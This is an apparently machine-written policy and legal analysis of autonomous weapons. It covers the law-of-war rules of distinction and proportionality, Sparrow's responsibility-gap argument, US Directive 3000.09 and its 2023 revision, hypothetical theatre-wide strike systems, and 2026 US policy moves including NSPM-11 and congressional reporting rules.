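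At the treaty negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and several other states criticised the phrase "those who plan or decide" because it might burden junior officers with their superiors' decisions. That dispute was about rank, so it is weak evidence about how the phrase applies to machines. Governments now disagree about human control. In statements from 2019 that Jensen cites, Germany and Greece supported the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while Britain said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may not always be practical or desirable.

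Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons can agree that the legal duties fall on people. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand distinction when they object that these weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, because the rule binds combatants. The ICRC is much more worried about these weapons, but it also says that the people using a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. It may therefore be lawful to use a weapon that can't recognise a civilian over a closed stretch of sea, but unlawful to use it in a town.

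Sari divides the verification of a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and picking out the particular object. One of his examples is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives on it. People do the legal classification before launch by deciding which radars count as hostile, and the drone does much of the other three parts. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off its attack. Return fire based only on a radar track has no such safeguard if the launcher drives away.

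Sari's argument also creates a difficulty for the ICRC. Nobody can weigh the harm from a strike against the gain without knowing the target and its surroundings, so if software chooses the target, proportionality can be judged only after the commander has switched the system on. The ICRC would solve this by limiting the system so tightly that even its worst possible strike would be lawful. That can work at sea, but at the edge of a town the worst strike might hit an occupied house after the launcher has left, so the ICRC's reading would probably forbid automatic return fire there. Jensen's reading would allow it if the software could weigh each shot well enough.

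Even on Jensen's reading, a commander needs good grounds for expecting the software to weigh each shot properly, because proportionality depends on what an attacker expects beforehand, not on how the strike turns out. Tests of whether the software recognises launchers would not provide those grounds.

### What counts as one attack

All three rules apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's scale of possible definitions of a single attack. Suppose a commander authorises a theatre-wide system to destroy rocket launchers for three days, and it fires 900 rockets at 400 launchers in 250 bursts. The commander has launched 900 attacks if each shot counts as one, 400 if each target does, 250 if each burst at a small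 group does, and one if an attack covers every target of the same type.

Whether the law treats the whole operation or each strike as the attack can change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose that 390 of the 400 launchers stand in open country, where the software predicts no civilian deaths, and ten stand beside blocks of flats, where it predicts 20 deaths each. The operation as a whole would then have 200 expected civilian deaths, or one for every two launchers. That average hides the ten strikes beside the flats, each of which has 20 expected deaths for a single launcher.

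Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of a single air-defence system, but says the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on launchers preparing a joint barrage could therefore count as one attack, but strikes on every launcher that appears in a theatre over three days could not.

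The ICRC therefore treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the system. On that view, the commander launched 400 attacks with one order and had to assess them all before knowing where most of the launchers would be. Article 36 (2015), a campaign group named after the treaty's article on weapons review, told a UN meeting that a commander has less control over a weapon's effects when the weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, when its target descriptions are broader, or when more objects around it fit those descriptions.

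A three-day order for a whole theatre does badly on at least the first two counts. At the earlier invented rate of 2 per cent an hour, 77 per cent of the places the commander had found clear at the start would have had civilians move close to them by the end. Six-hour orders for particular areas would give the commander far less to predict each time, though the staff would have to renew them often.

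### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use, so they do not clear individual strikes in advance. For an autonomous system, they have to assess what it will select as a target, which they cannot do without understanding how it behaves.

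States must conduct a new review when a change alters how a weapon functions or what effects it has. That is manageable for a shell that manufacturers seldom alter. But if engineers retrain a target-recognition model every two weeks and a full review takes eight, the model will be four versions ahead by the time the lawyers finish. Lawyers could skip the review for an update that only changes the colours on a map, but someone has to test a retrained model before deciding that it needs no review. A model that keeps learning in the field could change without any update. Khachatryan warns that the more adaptive such systems become, the harder it is to show that every use of force still complies with the law.

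Joining systems creates a similar problem. Lawyers might approve an air-defence network for shooting down missiles, and a long-range rocket for hitting targets that officers choose. If engineers then let the network fire the rocket, the army has a new way of attacking even though neither part has changed. Article 36 asked how a review leads to instructions that keep a weapon to its intended use, for example when a state has reviewed it only for defence. It also said that few states carry out reviews, and those that do have no common standard and publish little.

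One practical answer is to freeze the model during an operation and run every new version through the same tests, which should include ambulances, school buses and other things it must never select. Lawyers would review the permitted uses and the required test results, and would do so again if a version failed or the army wanted to use the system somewhere new. They could then see which updates need a full review, though this process would not replace one.

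### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A strike can break these rules without anyone clearly being to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could justly take the pilot's place:

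1. War can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the system's limits, or if it learned to act in ways that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for choices that the orders did not determine.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

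He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because either nobody is held responsible for the deaths, or the army punishes an officer for something the officer could not control.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. In his view, the least we owe an enemy is that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. He allows an exception for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He supports the second premise by comparing programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their adult children do.

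The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and he treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 the same way. His argument depends on a machine that acts for its own ends. He compares it to child soldiers, whom he describes as too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be blamed. Software that solves the weapon-target assignment problem is not such a machine, since the staff set the values it works from. An agent built on a language model comes closer, because it makes and revises plans.

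Sparrow also notes that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI's account of the target. This applies to Maven as much as to robot aircraft.

### Three replies

The first reply is that armies already know how to assign responsibility for what others do. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Criminal law can also hold a commander liable for crimes by subordinates that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent, but that doctrine fits machines badly because software cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own fault, such as sending a system that cannot recognise surrender against troops likely to give up. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to work by the legal scholar Neha Jain on other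 doctrines that courts might adapt.

States are also responsible for what their armed forces do. A state that breaks the law of war may owe compensation even if no court convicts an individual, so the machine's independence matters much less. State responsibility can bring the family money and perhaps an admission, but it does not provide the responsible person that Sparrow's first premise requires. It also depends heavily on the state that fired the weapon, which usually holds the evidence.

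The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He concludes in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". On this view, someone who knowingly sends out a system that may hit the wrong target has accepted that risk, just as an artillery officer does. This is a good answer when one officer sends one well-tested system against one kind of target.

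### One order and thousands of strikes

Suppose a three-day order leads to 2,000 strikes and 1 per cent of them hit the wrong target. A commander who knew that error rate accepted about 20 wrong strikes and can fairly be held responsible for that, for the limits in the order, and for leaving the system on. But the commander never considered any of the 20 buildings, so if a family asks why their house was hit, the truthful answer may be that the software makes mistakes at a certain rate.

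If fog raises the error rate to 10 per cent, about 200 strikes go wrong. The commander is to blame for the extra 180 only if better testing or monitoring would have revealed the problem. Staff might need a day to confirm the first mistake, and at 28 strikes an hour the system carries out about 670 more in that time. Once they report it, leaving the system on is a new decision, and the commander is clearly responsible for what follows. Short orders and pauses for damage assessment therefore reduce the number of wrong strikes and make it easier to hold someone responsible.

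Schulzke's distributed responsibility becomes less reassuring as more people are involved. For a single strike, a supplier may have trained the model, lawyers reviewed an earlier version, staff set the target values months before and a commander signed the order. Each may have acted reasonably, and an inquiry may blame whoever was nearest to the launch, much as the Army's did after a Patriot shot down the Navy jet in 2003. Some philosophers would have a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for everything the system does. This gives the relatives of those killed someone to hold responsible, but it means little if the officer has no power to limit or stop the system.

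Finding the responsible person also takes records. At the September 2026 hearing in Congress, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The law does not specifically require this. Military Times also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding for the department's civilian-harm data platform had ended. Without a record of which version of the software was running, what it recommended and what the officer saw, investigators may be unable to tell whether the order or the model was at fault.

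### Dignity

Some opponents believe it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it never makes a mistake and someone always takes responsibility. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports the argument that in effect delegating such decisions to machines undermines the dignity of the combatants attacked and the civilians put at risk. On this view, a person's death should result from another person's judgement that there was sufficient reason for it.

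One objection is that using older weapons shows no more respect for the people killed. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and a shell kills people the gunner never saw. Sparrow can accept this about mines, because he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Shells are harder for him to explain. If dignity requires attention to the individual, an officer who approves a dot on a map in five seconds shows the launcher's crew no more respect than leaving the decision to software would. If it requires only that a person decided to use force in that place for a reason, a commander who set careful limits on automatic fire has also met that requirement. Either way, the argument does not distinguish automatic return fire from ordinary artillery.

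The argument is stronger against software that picks out individuals, as Israeli officers said Lavender did. A gunner who shells a launcher makes no judgement about any member of its crew, but a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a judgement about that person, and anyone who acts on the score without checking it leaves that judgement to the machine. The argument does not apply to an interceptor that destroys a missile with nobody aboard.

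Requiring human approval out of respect for dignity may also lead to more deaths. If a campaign would cause 20 wrongful deaths with human approval and ten with a fully automatic system, requiring approval for dignity alone would mean accepting ten more deaths. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that no army has shown such a system to be safer. That may be true, but it is a claim about accuracy, and better software could make it false.

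## US policy: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

US policy allows weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them first. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive governs how the Department of Defense designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It does not cover other agencies, such as the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

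### Definitions and the human judgement standard

The directive classifies weapons by which targeting decisions people leave to the machine. A semi-autonomous weapon system, unlike an autonomous one, engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense says such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as one model of tank. A weapon sent to destroy the six rocket launchers in a particular column is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any launcher of that model is autonomous.

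A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, rank the targets the operators select, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is an instruction to the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither passage sets a minimum decision time or requires anyone to look at each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the standard calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A naval commander who lets software fire for four hours over a closed stretch of sea could meet the standard.

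The directive is more specific about the operator interface. Operators must be able to see which actions the system will perform and which they have to perform themselves, and they need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The Patriot units in Iraq in 2003 lacked this clarity when an order to make launchers ready also caused one to fire.

### Testing without a pass mark

Weapons of both kinds must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more operator input. After the first round of operational testing, engineers must test any later changes to make sure they have not weakened a critical safety feature. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software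 with new data, which would help them correct a fault that every battery shares.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so numbers may exist in other documents. DOT&E, the test office that Hegseth cut in 2025, has much of the responsibility for setting test standards and for collecting data once a weapon is in use.

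AI in weapons must also be consistent with the department's five ethical principles, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes having a way to switch the AI off if it behaves in unintended ways. The department's 2021 memo on responsible AI is not binding, but the directive gives the principles more force for weapons by requiring officials to check that a system is consistent with them before approving it.

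### Who approves a weapon

Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding (entry into operational use). Three officials must all approve at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers advises them.

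Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against urgent or overwhelming attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised systems that fire at equipment to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
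- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

An exempt weapon must still meet the judgement and testing standards and go through the department's ordinary approvals. Department guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any reviewing official asks. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver therefore replaces six approvals with a single decision by an official who outranks the reviewers.

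It is unclear how often weapons have gone through the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. By January 2023 officials would no longer comment on individual weapons. The public therefore has no example of what the reviewers accept as appropriate judgement or of a weapon they rejected.

### No ban and no required human in the loop

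Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule and never uses the phrase "in the loop". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that engages targets without further input from an operator, and several pages explain how to get such a weapon approved.

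The official may have been describing practice. Tan reads current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed one, but notes that the department has never said so directly. If that is the practice, three reviewers can change it without changing the directive.

Some people have made the opposite mistake of reading the directive as a ban. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. It also does not prohibit weapons that target people, but lethal autonomous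 weapons of this kind always need the senior reviews or a waiver.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz described the revision as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department has to renew, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one was due. Most of the changes, including a flow chart and the new working group, made the process clearer. A few changed which weapons need review.

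| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defence of bases and crewed platforms | Static or onboard systems | Networked systems as well |
| Exempt defence of uncrewed vehicles | None | Supervised systems that fire at equipment |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
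| Legal review before approval | Excluded from the waiver | No exclusion in the waiver clause |

The change to networked defence matters most for a theatre system. The Department of Defense wrote the 2012 text with a gun on a ship or a battery beside a base in mind. The 2023 text exempts a battery located away from the base it defends, and the operator supervising it may be in a third place.

The last change in the table is probably less alarming than it looks. The current waiver covers everything in the review section, including its legal reviews, but another section requires the armed services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, and a waiver does not remove that duty. Dropping the rule on lost communications may also make little difference, because a drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and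 so needs senior review, unless another exemption covers it.

Human Rights Watch compared the two versions of the directive and found the new one inadequate. It objected that the waiver remained and that the department still had not defined "appropriate" or said who decides what is appropriate. It also criticised several wording changes. An unnamed Pentagon official answered some of these points at a briefing in January 2023.

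One change was to drop the word "control" in several places. The official said this was for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. But the department kept the word where it matters most, in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which still requires that "operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets.

Human Rights Watch also worried about the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or things that operators did not intend to target, while the revision refers to force "against" them. A strike on the intended fuel depot that also cut off a hospital's electricity might no longer count as unintended. The official replied that the department meant to broaden the definition, not narrow it. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral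 damage, which partly answers the objection, but someone still has to decide what is unacceptable.

A third change weakened the promise about testing. The 2012 text said its measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text says they will provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, since no number of tests can rule out a rare failure. But it leaves reviewers to decide how much confidence is sufficient, which they do in private.

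Supporters and critics largely agreed on the revision's practical effect. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was probably meant to let project managers know they could proceed. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

### A theatre system that recommends strikes

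Suppose the Pentagon builds a network that connects a theatre's radars, satellites, missile batteries and long-range rockets. In the most cautious version, which would work much like Maven, the software proposes which enemy launchers to strike and with which rockets, and an officer must approve before anything fires.

Whether the directive applies to the network depends on how officials classify it. If they treat it as part of a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, but it must still meet the directive's standards for testing, displays and human judgement. If they treat it as ordinary command software, it falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems.

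It is also unclear who selects the target. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which is what an approving officer decides. The 2023 glossary defines it as the identification of a target for engagement. Software that picks one launcher out of 10,000 vehicles arguably does that before the officer sees anything. On a strict reading, this version would not be autonomous, because it needs approval, nor clearly semi-autonomous, because the operator did not identify the target. Officials would probably count the approval as selection, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets software point out potential targets to operators.

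If the department intends to use a setting that fires unless the officer cancels, the network has an autonomous mode and needs review for offensive strikes. A setting that nobody intends to use is harder to classify. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which could plausibly count as autonomous, although the American company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

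A theatre commander cannot turn the setting on for strikes without specific approval. The directive requires this approval before any combatant commander, including the heads of the regional commands, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that would take it outside the exemptions. But if the commander orders officers to approve every recommendation immediately, no review follows, because the software's functions have not changed. The main safeguard is then the duty to use appropriate care, which depends on the same commander.

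### A theatre system that defends under supervision

In the defensive version, the network chooses interceptors and fires them at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, but it needs no senior review if it meets every condition of an exemption.

A raid of twenty sea-skimming missiles on a crewed ship meets them easily. The missiles are equipment, the attack is urgent, there are people on the ship, and the exemption covers networked defence. Other cases are less certain:

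- The exemption is for "local defense", and the text does not say how large an area is local. A battery that protects one base from 50 kilometres away probably qualifies. A network that moves interceptors around a whole theatre may not.
- The defended place has to be an installation with personnel. A power station with staff probably counts, but the city around it fits the phrase less well.
- The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack, meaning one large enough to overwhelm the defenders. A single propeller-driven drone that takes ten minutes to arrive is arguably neither.
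- The target must be equipment. A fighter jet is equipment, but it has a pilot, as the friendly jets that Patriot shot down in 2003 did.

The directive does not settle whether a distant battery must cease fire when its supervisor loses the network link, a question that could decide whether a base survives an attack that begins with jamming. Breaking Defense concluded that the battery could keep firing under the 2023 exemption, but the text does not clearly support that. An operator-supervised system must be designed so that operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and an operator without a link cannot do so.

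Even with a working link, the supervisor may be too slow. If the network launches an interceptor every two seconds and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the launches, the network will fire ten more interceptors in that time. That might be acceptable if the targets are decoys over the sea, but not if they are airliners.

This version skips the senior reviews, so it depends more on the ordinary ones, which the Pentagon is speeding up for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish their reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The order does not change the rules on using these weapons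 in operations. Ten days may be enough to review a gun that shoots down small drones, but it would be very short for software that also controls long-range interceptors.

### A theatre system that attacks

In the offensive version, the commander orders the network to destroy enemy rocket launchers for three days, and the software decides which vehicles are launchers and strikes them. The commander has chosen a class of target rather than a specific group of targets, so the network is an autonomous weapon system. Attacking launchers across a theatre is not local defence, so the network needs both senior reviews or a waiver, even if an operator watches the strikes and can stop them.

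Before formal development, the reviewers would have to verify that the design keeps strikes within the time and area the commander intended and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They would also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they would need test results from realistic conditions, proof that engineers can reprogram the software fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and a completed legal review. A monitoring scheme would have to detect changes in the surroundings, in the use of the system and in its incoming data. If done seriously, this monitoring might catch an outdated record like the one of the school at Minab.

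The reviews would also apply if the Army connected systems it already owned, because linking an existing air-defence network to an existing rocket for automatic return fire would create a new autonomous weapon. The defensive exemption covers systems that intercept an attack, so it would not cover a rocket that strikes an enemy launcher after the launcher has fired.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be used to avoid the reviews, because it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be urgent. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could be described as defending a drone in enemy territory. If a theatre commander had 500 drones over enemy land, using software to strike every radar and missile launcher able to shoot them down would amount to a large offensive, but the software's designers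 could still describe it as supervised defence. The reviewers would have good reason to reject that reading, but they might never see the case, because officials first decide whether a system needs review and consult the working group only if they want to.

| Version | Category | Senior review | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and people approve | Semi-autonomous, if it is a weapon system | No | Whether command software is a weapon system |
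| Defends under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it meets an exemption | How far "local defense" reaches, and what happens if the link fails |
| Chooses and strikes offensively | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding, unless waived | Whether officials could call it the defence of drones |

The Pentagon can experiment with all three without senior review. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, including laboratory research and field experiments. But a prototype needs senior review if troops use it in a real operation, because that use counts as fielding under the directive, regardless of how the department bought the prototype.

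### Weapon systems and command software

Most of these uncertainties come from applying rules about weapon systems to software that directs many weapons. For the meaning of "weapon system", the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. If a launcher cannot fire without the theatre network, the network would be part of the weapon system. But if the launcher also has its own fire control computer, officials could argue that the network only sends it requests.

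CSIS wants to end that argument by changing the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. The offensive version of the theatre network would then clearly need review. CSIS adds that the President's June 2026 order for a new directive requires AI itself to be controllable, not just the munitions it directs.

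This proposal fits the directive's logic, but CSIS goes too far in saying that the directive should also cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include a program that only ranks targets for officers, and perhaps one that decides which battery gets ammunition. The reviewers could soon have more software than they can examine. A narrower test would be whether the program's output can reach a launcher without a person's approval.

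Counting software as a weapon would also make updates harder. A modified autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If engineers retrained the network's target-recognition model every two weeks, someone would have to decide 26 times a year whether it needed new reviews. The directive does not define "substantially", and a model can start to make different mistakes after a change that looks small.

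Tan, writing for the legal website Just Security, argues for updating the definitions instead of an overhaul. He wants the Pentagon to say how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks and perhaps tractors. If the search is permitted, a weapon that officials classed as semi-autonomous is in effect choosing its own targets.

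Second, Tan asks the Pentagon to say where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit into its categories. He accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of platforms than in any one weapon, which is close to CSIS's diagnosis. CSIS proposes an answer, while Tan mostly asks the department for one.

CSIS's definition would bring the command software under the directive, while Tan's clarification would stop a loosely described target group from making an autonomous attack look semi-autonomous. A theatre system needs both, since its software may direct thousands of weapons and its commanders will often describe targets as groups. Neither would settle what level of judgement is appropriate. A bill that a Senate panel has approved would define that level, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

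### Faster adoption and a new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's plans for AI changed faster in 2026 than its rules for autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy memo set the goal of an "AI-first" force across the whole department. This goal does not change who must approve a weapon, but it puts pressure on the people who decide whether a system needs approval.

The joint targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg News reviewed, followed in April. It describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors. If those systems carry out strikes, the directive would class them as operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon could field such a system for missile defence now without senior review, but each one used for attacks would need both reviews, and the doctrine does not remove that requirement.

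The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier automation cautions that it cannot replace human thinking. The doctrine says relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it provides none. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons.

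### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also revoked the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Freedberg reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) that experts saw NSPM-11 mainly as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons.

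The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. The new text must keep up with AI's capabilities, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and match the administration's wider policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could cite the first aim to drop the senior reviews or the second to strengthen them.

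The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgement. Its nearest equivalent is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A commander who stops a system after its first wrong strike has taken corrective action, so controllability is a lower standard than approving each strike. It is also lower than the directive's rule for supervised systems, which requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. Replacing human judgement with controllability would loosen the policy considerably, but nothing in the order requires the Pentagon to do so.

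Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire, including by software that recommends targets. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that adversaries might manipulate systems the Pentagon fielded in haste. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

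The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators may learn of a revision before the public does.

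### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new military command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems in all the services. A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

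Accounts differ on how much of this needs Congress's approval. Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new unified command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law. It adds that the Senate must confirm the command's four-star commander and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The November memo allows for delay, noting that the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

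The directive applies to every combatant command, so the new one would also have to submit any offensive system that chooses its own targets to the same reviewers. The Army may test the directive sooner, because its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. The directive requires no senior review for launchers that drive themselves and shoot at targets an officer has picked. But if the order means launchers that pick the targets, the Army will need both approvals or a waiver within about two years.

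## Limits set by Congress, AI suppliers and international talks

The Pentagon can revoke Directive 3000.09 itself. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews it requires, and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered a new version. During 2026, members of Congress, the AI company Anthropic and most of the world's governments tried to set limits that the department could not lift by itself.

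### What the Pentagon already has to tell Congress

Congress has so far required reports on autonomous weapons but has not given itself the power to block one. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces three reporting duties to successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defence policy and authorise spending.

| Act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
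|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Any waiver of the directive | Within 30 days |

The waiver notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must be unclassified, though the department can add a classified annex. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so replacing the current directive would not end the duty.

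The committees may still not learn of a waiver until a month after it is granted. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, so much of a weapon's use in a campaign could come before Congress learned that officials had waived its reviews. The duty to notify also covers only waivers. Officials would owe no notice if they decided that a theatre air-defence network fits the directive's exemption for local defence, though the yearly report might reveal the network later.

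The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a fire control program with 200 users might not, even if it directed every launcher in a theatre. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that Congress set no minimum level of performance.

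### The Senate committee's rules on human judgement

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write the existing review process into statute. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would have to make sure that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The bill would forbid the military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

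Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the bill as essentially banning lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". How strict the ban is depends on what "appropriate" means, which the directive leaves open. The committee tries to address this mainly with a second phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", which comes from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot.

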